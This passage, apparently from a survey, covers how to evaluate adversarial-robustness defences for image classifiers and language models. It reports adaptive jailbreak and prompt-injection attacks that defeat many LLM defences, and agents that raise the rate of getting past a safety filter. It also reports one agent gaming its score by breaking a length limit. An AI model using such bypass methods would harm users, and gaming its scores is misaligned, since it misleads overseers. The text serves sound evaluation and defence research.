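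On the first measure, a PGD-trained network scored 0.72 at a budget of 8/255. Feature Scatter scored 0.48, Adversarial Interpolation 0.45, and a network trained on large one-step examples 0.07. However, an ordinary undefended network, which PGD fools on every picture, scored 0.06. A low score is therefore suspicious only in a network that seems to resist attacks. Scores also vary with the network's design, so the evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. Both measures rely on PGD's final direction being right, so a network that misdirects PGD at every step could still score well.

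In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two were adversarially trained, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Under attack at 0.1, their average loss ended at nearly the same level (0.388 and 0.440), but under attack at 0.2, the first had 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first wrong label is a better one. But this compares loss at one attack budget with accuracy at another. At 0.1, where Durgule recorded the curves, the networks had 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so one would expect similar curves.

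Durgule's results on gradient directions are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients had a similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, even though the second network did better under PGD. Either a robust network can have poorly aligned gradients, or PGD is missing adversarial examples in the second network. Durgule used only PGD, so the results don't show which is true.

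Some designers use measurements like these to argue that their own defences don't mask gradients. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss over tiny steps in random directions, and finds that the two agree closely. This check can catch a wrong gradient, but not one that is correct at the picture itself and misleading a little further away, which is the problem with networks trained on one-step examples. The longest step in the check was 0.01 in ℓ2 distance, whereas a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move even a small CIFAR-10 picture by about 1.7.

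A more telling experiment is to remove the gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this with a purifier that compresses images, replacing its gradient with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had contributed little or nothing. Such experiments are useful, but each suits particular defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems together.

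### Failures that are not masking

An attack can also fail despite good gradients because it stops too early. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-evaluated an ensemble that its designers had tested with only 10 steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

Faulty attack code can also make a model look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four of the most popular attack libraries returned the last image it generated, even if that image failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. When they repeated the original test of one defence, this error hid successful attacks on 23% of the images.

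An attack may also succeed at the wrong task. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) doubles the number of classes, so a network for ten classes computes twenty scores. Each real class, such as "cat", gets a dummy partner. Training steers the network mainly towards "cat" for clean images of cats and mainly towards "dummy cat" for altered ones. At test time, the system converts dummy labels back to real ones, so an attack that only changes "cat" to "dummy cat" doesn't cause an error.

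A standard attack tries to push some other score above the score for "cat". The easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", because the network has learned to send altered cats there. With made-up scores, the attack might go like this:

| Picture | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | cat |
| After a standard attack | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 | cat |
| After an attack on both cat scores | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | dog |

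The standard attack has reached its goal in the second row and stops, but the defender still gives the right answer. To do any harm, the attacker has to satisfy a stricter condition:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max z_i, the second maximum running over all classes i except y and y + K

Here z stands for the scores, y is the correct class, K is the number of real classes and y + K is the dummy partner of y. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack for this condition. It pushes down both scores at once and puts more weight on whichever is higher at that step. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The AutoAttack figures below come from Wang and colleagues:

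| Training | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, dummy classes | DAWA, dummy classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |

The dummy classes appeared to add as much as 12 points. Under DAWA, all three networks did worse than networks trained the same way without dummy classes do under AutoAttack. Against the first network, DAWA did more damage in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

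Comparing black-box with white-box attacks would not have exposed this mistake, since every attack in AutoAttack, including the gradient-free one, has the same objective. Wang and colleagues convert the labels outside the network that the attacker differentiates, and count this as a further obstacle for real attackers. But a white-box attacker knows about the conversion and can target the final label.

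### Six checks on the attack

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six automatic checks, each with a remedy:

| What goes wrong | When the check raises an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the picture | EOT |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a harmless picture | Return the best picture found |
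| No convergence | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps, or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The result fools the model under attack but not the defended system | A loss that covers the whole defence |
| Bad objective | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

The evaluator first checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on about ten pictures and fixes any problems. The evaluator then runs the attack and checks for lost successes, convergence and transfer. If these checks find no problems and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it on ten pictures without a limit.

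Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences with flawed evaluations. Every original evaluation set off at least one alarm. The defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy in those evaluations, but at most 9% in the repaired ones. Nobody had previously broken deep neural rejection, one of the seven, which adds a class for suspicious inputs. PGD sometimes got stuck in that class, and an attack that avoided it and took more steps cut accuracy from 75% to 3%. Two sound evaluations set off no alarms. These results are a little less impressive than they look, because the researchers set the alarm thresholds using the same models.

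Pintor and colleagues also tested six prominent defences with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Even with no limit on how much it could change a picture, the attack failed on some pictures for all six, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least three, because Gomes ran plain PGD without a limit on defences from the same three papers and it fooled the networks on every picture. The failures probably reflect how the self-adjusting attack behaves when it can make enormous changes, which is little reason to doubt its results at a limit of 8/255.

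An evaluation that passes every check may still have missed a stronger attack. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, where a program that passes its tests can still contain bugs. Their checks also depend on the evaluator applying them to the right system. For instance, the transfer check should catch the mistake with dummy classes, but only if the evaluator compares the network's raw prediction with the final label.

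### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead try the attack on a task where they know that adversarial examples exist. For each test picture, the evaluator does the following:

1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Draw random pictures well inside the budget and put them in class 0, together with the original.
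3. Draw one or more random pictures at the very edge of the budget and put them in class 1.
4. Train a new last layer to separate the two classes without a single error. If that proves impossible, skip this picture.
5. Run the original attack from the test picture, and record whether it finds anything in class 1.
6. Run a random search with about as many tries, to see how hard the task was.

Every picture from step 3 is an adversarial example for the new network, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. PGD would score zero against the rounding defence, because rounding still makes all the slopes zero.

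They applied the test to 13 published defences that had been broken by later attacks or by their own. The original evaluations of 11 of these failed the test. In one of those evaluations, the attack scored only 0.04 because a coding error let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

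For a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the evaluator needs two versions of the test. The detector accepts the planted examples in the first version and rejects them in the second, so in the second the attack must find inputs that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack designed to account for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

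Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack could correct it. The planted task can't expose this error, because the new network always labels the starting picture correctly. In the other, the evaluation of Feature Scatter, the task was too easy, and random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

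The evaluator can make the task harder by adding pictures to class 0 or easier by adding them to class 1. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. Nearly any attack would eventually pass this way, so the result is informative only if random search does much worse on the same version.

A pass shows that the attack can find the planted examples, which may be easier to find than the real ones. The test also replaces the last layer, so it can miss tricks located there, such as dummy classes, unless the evaluator builds them into the planted task too. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call the test a necessary condition, and ask designers of unusual defences to write their own versions. A failed test removes the evidence that the defence is strong, but doesn't prove that it is weak.

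Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give a few training pictures a wrong label, train the defended network, and then search for a small change to each picture that restores the correct label. With PGD-based training and 1% of the pictures mislabelled, the search succeeded on 91.1% of the mislabelled pictures whose wrong label the network had learned. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of normal test pictures. Jung and Szyller take the gap as a sign of weaknesses that standard evaluation misses. But they chose pictures close to the boundary between two classes and then trained the network to get them wrong, so a high success rate is not surprising. There may also be no small change that restores the correct label, so a failed search wouldn't show that the attack is weak.

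## Adaptive attacks and how hard an evaluator must try

The checks by Pintor, Zimmermann and their colleagues show whether an attack works as intended, but an attack can pass them and still be the wrong one for a particular defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that only the threat model may restrict this attacker, and that if the defence changes after an evaluation, it must be tested with a new adaptive attack.

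A strong generic attack isn't adaptive, however much computation it uses. AutoAttack runs thousands of steps but attacks every defence the same way, which is why it gave a wrong estimate of the dummy-class defence's robustness. White-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive either, since an attacker may have every weight and still be unaware of the defence.

An attacker without access to the model's weights can still adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two attackers on a web agent, a language model that operates websites for a user. The non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one fixed set of misleading pages. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack for that defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) measures how well nine image defences work as an adaptive black-box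 attacker grows stronger.

### Why the failure of an old attack says little

A robustness claim covers every change the threat model allows, so a single successful attack refutes it, no matter who invents the attack or when. An attacker who knows the system can study the defence before choosing a method, but existing attacks were designed to break earlier models. PGD, for example, can fail against a new defence that merely masks its gradients.

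Designers also know the standard attacks, try them during development and seldom publish a defence that falls to them. Most published defences will therefore resist those attacks, whether or not they are robust. Suppose that 10 of 100 new defences are robust, and that the standard attacks fail against all 10 but also against 80 of the other 90. Learning that these attacks failed against a particular defence should raise a reader's confidence that it is robust from 10% to only 11%. If an adaptive attack can break 80 of the 90 weak defences, its failure against that defence should raise the reader's confidence to 50%.

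These numbers are invented, but a low starting point is reasonable. According to Zhang and colleagues, all defences without a proof end up broken, except those based on adversarial training. An old attack is still worth running, because the evaluator can stop if it succeeds.

### Thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tried to adapt

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper covers thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reports on every defence chosen. The designers of almost all thirteen had run attacks that they considered adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues still cut every defence's accuracy well below the published figure. One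 group of designers didn't reply to them, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Tramèr et al. chose each attack by reading the defence's paper and then its code, and listing reasons why the defence might fail. They identified the defence's most important component, wrote a loss that would be high only if the attack succeeded, and ran a plain gradient attack on it. When that failed, they used what they had learned to revise the loss. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

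One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, here the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive and make the output jump. The designers intended this because it deprives attackers of a usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their tests, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack.

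Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss around an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. A gradient measures the slope only at the current point, so at each of 100 steps they instead estimated the average slope from 20,000 random changes about as large as the budget, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps accuracy above 40% at this budget, so the new component had made the network much weaker.

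Another defence, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect adversarial examples. It watches the lead, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the score of some other class. Clean pictures should keep most of their lead when the defender adds random noise. Leaving out some rescaling, the detector rejects an input if

(lead without noise) − (average lead with noise) > threshold

Some made-up numbers show what the attacker has to achieve:

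| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Smallest change that flips the label | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| Scores matched to a clean picture, with and without noise | 8 | 7 | 1 |

PGD raises the lead far above its level in any clean picture, and adding noise removes much of that lead. An attack that makes the smallest possible change ends right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label back. The designers had tested PGD with EOT, the usual method for handling randomness. EOT helps keep the wrong label in place under noise, but the lead is still suspiciously high.

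Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean picture x* of another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

where z is the list of class scores and x′ the altered picture. The classifier mislabelled every result, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% that its designers had claimed. Averaging this new loss over the noise reduced detection to 0%, lower than the detector's false alarm rate on clean pictures. The designers had adapted their attack to the randomness but not to the quantity that the detector measures. Matching another picture's scores is much harder on an adversarially trained network, so the detector may do better there.

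Designers can also misread their own results. An ensemble that used error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same solid grey. Its designers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but a chain of logarithms and exponentials was making the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed that chain, applied a few standard refinements and reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

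### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models focuses on two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that defences against attacks on language models are harder to evaluate than defences for image classifiers. Deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement, the attacker can usually submit any text, and gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. People often find better attacks than programs do. Evaluators commonly use another language model to judge the answers, but these judges make mistakes, and a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge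 misses. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so two evaluators may be testing different systems under the same name. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most designers of such defences no longer used strong adaptive attacks. They relied on fixed lists of known attacks, or on generic searches with little computation. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences themselves. They distinguish three levels of access. The attacker may have the weights and gradients, may see the model's scores for each possible output, or may see only the final output. Their attacks belong to four families:

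- Gradient methods estimate which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model revise the most promising ones.
- Human red-teaming leaves the work to people.

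All four repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best and revising. The automated attacks had these success rates, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model for the detectors:

| Approach | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
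| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure, which was how accurately the attacker could make the model perform another task. The accuracy was over 80%, about the same as without a defence. The original papers for most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign.

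Knowing how the MELON defence works makes it easier to attack. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and the code. A generic attack can therefore achieve most of the success rate of an informed one if it searches hard enough.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, yet at least one of them succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that it and the contestants both attempted. This comparison favours the contestants because it pools all their attempts but gives the search one run per scenario. The best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them.

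The results don't show that every defence for language models fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit only some tasks. The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, at 75% with no defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures but didn't test this.

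Later work supports the exception for defences that restrict what the whole system may do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against prompt injection with a cheap automated attack that adapts to each, and finds that some still offer protection, especially those that restrict the whole system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a near-zero success rate for a strong, optimised attack would be real evidence for such defences, but that it is still unknown whether they would achieve this. The models themselves remain vulnerable. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know*, reports a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and none was immune.

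### When a failed attack becomes evidence

A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with planted adversarial examples on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The evaluation's attack found the planted examples for only 60% of images, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues ask for, so its failure to break the real defence was weak evidence of robustness.

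How long a capable attacker has tried also matters. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents one attack keystroke by keystroke. It took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break, which was not an unusual time. Suppose again that 10 of 100 new defences are robust, and that every 2.5 hours of expert work on each defence breaks half of the weak ones still standing:

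| Hours spent on each defence | Share of unbroken defences that are robust |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 97% |

On these assumptions, an expert's failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness after an afternoon but strong evidence after a week. The last figure is too optimistic, because the 2.5 hours come from attacks that worked. If 5 of the 90 weak defences would fall only to an idea that nobody has had yet, the share of unbroken defences that are robust could never rise above 10 in 15, or 67%, however long the expert kept applying known methods. *A Partial Break* points out that a defence is still valuable if it forces attackers to find a new idea, because breaking it teaches researchers something about adversarial examples.

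A defence's designer usually decides when to stop attacking it. Another day of attacks takes time and can only make the published result worse. *APEX* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate for its own defence on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried AutoDojo on a third benchmark, but left out the result because AutoDojo added little pressure beyond the original attacks. They say this applies only to the attack and model they used. An attack may achieve little because it is weak or because the defence is strong, and readers could better judge which if they had the figures.

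Attackers, unlike defenders, have an incentive to make a defence look weak, and a bug in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere made that defence look weaker than it was. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence when the attack's budget is enforced. The corrected attack by Zhang and colleagues left 13.8% accuracy on a version trained with the public code. These figures are for different models, so they don't contradict each other, though each comes from a party with an interest in the outcome. Both are well below the 47.9% accuracy that remained under AutoAttack.

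### Computing power and the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries, which would take a machine making a billion billion guesses a second about ten trillion years. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used about two million random changes per picture, which is a lot for a researcher but far less than guessing a key would require. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

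Most of the twelve defences didn't force the attacker to make many queries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find a successful attack. The median was 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed.

An imperfect defence can still provide real security when the attacker has few attempts. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If a company blocks an account after ten failures, and each attempt succeeds independently at these rates, MELON lowers the attacker's chance of success from 69% to 4%. This estimate is rough because contestants learn from their failures and differ in skill. In the same contest, however, the success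 rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting.

Rando and colleagues discuss a related view, that layers of imperfect safeguards may make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers have protected users, but object that the systems become too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly. A defense that relies on attacks taking too much effort is easiest to justify when the designer states the assumed limit in the threat model, for instance as a maximum number of queries. It does little against a white-box attacker, who can search for attacks on a private copy, and it weakens as attacks become easier to build.

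### AI agents that build attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues soon automated part of the work with a program that assembles attacks from reusable components (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021). On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better.

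AI agents can also read a defence's code and write new attack code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They chose 211 papers with public code, but most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort, and the 51 implementations come from 46 papers. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

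The best agent in the first version of the study, from early 2025, got this far on the 51 published defences:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Ran the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtained a gradient | 22 |
| Made a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Made PGD work | 11 |

The agent could run a standard attack on unfamiliar code, but it got stuck when the attack had to be adaptive. It never found a fix for obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way. Attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. In the final version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences. Several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones, so much of the difficulty comes from messy research code.

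*Claudini* (2026) uses agents to invent better algorithms for attacking language models. An agent starts with more than 30 existing methods and their results, writes a new variant, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and repeats. In one experiment, the agents targeted a safety filter, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The best existing method got past it on 48% of harmful requests, and the best new one on 80%. In another experiment, the agents developed attacks on unrelated models. The best of these attacks succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% of the time for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

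*Claudini* presents this process as an automated form of adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum test for any new defence. The term "adaptive" fits the first experiment better than the second, in which no agent had seen MetaSecAlign when it wrote the attack. The second result instead shows how much stronger a generic attack can become. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and they did much worse without the library. Since Tramèr and colleagues also needed only known techniques, recombination may be enough to break many defences.

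A designer can now use cheap agents to run a long, varied search without hiring an expert, so the lack of one is no longer an excuse for a weak evaluation. Attackers can use agents in the same way. An agent's failure to break a defence is weaker evidence than a success, because old software or misleading gradients may have kept it from testing the defence itself. Successes need checking too. After running out of real improvements, one agent in *Claudini* began to game its score, partly by exceeding the length limit on the attack. Its score improved on the task it was practising, but the attack did no better on new requests.

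## Proposed standards for evaluation

The results of adaptive attacks depend on the evaluator's skill and honesty, so two evaluators can report very different figures for the same defence. Researchers have proposed checklists, fixed sets of attacks and public leaderboards to prevent common errors and make results comparable. Governments and standards bodies have published their own documents. Some researchers would rather replace attacks with proofs.

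### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from errors they had seen in published evaluations. It has three groups of advice. The first covers errors that can invalidate a robustness claim, the second covers errors that can hide a weak defence, and the third matters only in some evaluations.

| Group | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Severe flaws | State a precise threat model. Attack the whole defence adaptively. Release the code and the trained model. Report clean accuracy. Run basic sanity tests. Plot accuracy against the budget. Compare attacks input by input. Describe every attack and its settings. |
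| Common pitfalls | Use attacks that really differ, including some without gradients and some built on another model. Average over randomness. Replace steps that have no useful slope. Check that the attack has converged. Try other settings. Compare with the corrected results of earlier work. Test other kinds of change if the defence is meant to be general. |
| Special cases | Look for a proof. Try random noise. Run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Remove parts of the defence. Try any new attack on defences already known to be broken. Consider data other than images. |

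Several items match the warning signs of gradient masking described earlier. Others guard against using attacks that only seem varied. PGD and the older basic iterative method differ only in where they start, so running both adds little. Testing with the attack used in training is risky, even if it was once the strongest available, because training has tuned the defence against it. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using an attack that sees only the model's labels. This kind of attack is slow, but designers are less likely to disable it by accident, since a defence can flatten or hide the model's scores without changing the label.

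To check convergence, the evaluator doubles the number of steps and sees whether the attack improves. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but the attack on one defence needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step count is hard to justify as part of the threat model.

For a randomised defence, the evaluator should first fix the random values and attack that version. If it still resists, the attack is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate falls.

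The standards include clean accuracy because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless where attacks are rare. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs also needs a curve showing how many attacks it catches at each rate of false alarms. Bunzel wants evaluators to report the accuracy of a comparable undefended network as well, so that readers can see how much the defence lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the defended networks on RobustBench lose 3.5 points on average compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 they lose 17.5 points, or 14.0 if only exact matches count.

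Defence papers should release their code because re-evaluation is slow without it. The researchers who tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues counted only about one paper that re-evaluates defences for every ten that propose them. When a re-evaluation exists, later papers should use its result. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and an attack then cut this to 80%, later papers should compare their results with 80%.

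Carlini and colleagues warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences then known, did not satisfy them all. Each item is on the list because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that turned out to be wrong. The list therefore covers mistakes made up to February 2019, and Carlini and colleagues expected researchers to make different ones later.

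### Scoring each input against its worst attack

One item on the checklist concerns arithmetic. Suppose a model labels four images correctly, attack A then fools it on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on images 3 and 4:

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
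| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An evaluator who reports the best single attack would publish 50%. But an attacker can look at the image before choosing an attack, so the true worst case is 0%. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

mean over x of ( min over a of c(a, x) ) ≤ min over a of ( mean over x of c(a, x) )

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example score, which takes each image's worst result across all attacks. This score can't be higher than the accuracy under the best single attack, because an image's worst result is at most its result under any particular attack.

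Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often very close in practice. The rule still prevents unhelpful comparisons, such as a claim that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should compare average results over several random draws. Otherwise a single lucky success counts as a break, and adding more attacks lowers the defence's score even if none of them is effective.

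### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for every new defence, and designed AutoAttack to fill the gap. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself.
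2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores and gets 5,000 queries.

A badly chosen step size in ordinary PGD can make a weak model look robust. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. This lets the attack explore the region with long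 steps before refining its best result with shorter ones.

The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. The ballot classifiers of the earlier section defeated PGD because the computer rounded the gradient of a very confident network to zero. A designer can cause this on any network by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which changes no label. Croce and Hein use a ratio of score differences instead:

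−( z_y − highest other score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. If the picture shows a cat and the scores are 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the loss is −1.5 / 3.0 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −150 / 300, which is still −0.5. The loss rises above zero when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a version of this formula that targets a chosen class.

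Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings, such as its 100 steps, for all datasets, models and distance measures. Evaluators therefore have nothing to tune, and designers can't make a defense look more robust by choosing settings that weaken the attack.

AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It lowered the published robustness figure for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The remaining figure came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of it. AutoAttack was also tested on nine randomised versions of defences, with the gradient averaged over 20 draws. All nine were less robust than reported, seven by more than ten points.

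Three of the CIFAR-10 results show why the set needs different kinds of attack. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
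| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

A different attack was strongest against each network. FAB was the best single attack on the second network but had no effect on the third. In the second row, the four attacks together broke almost two percentage points more of the images than FAB did alone, which shows the effect of the per-example rule on a real model.

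Croce and Hein don't present AutoAttack as the ultimate attack. They want it to be the minimum test for any new defence.

### RobustBench and the risk of a fixed target

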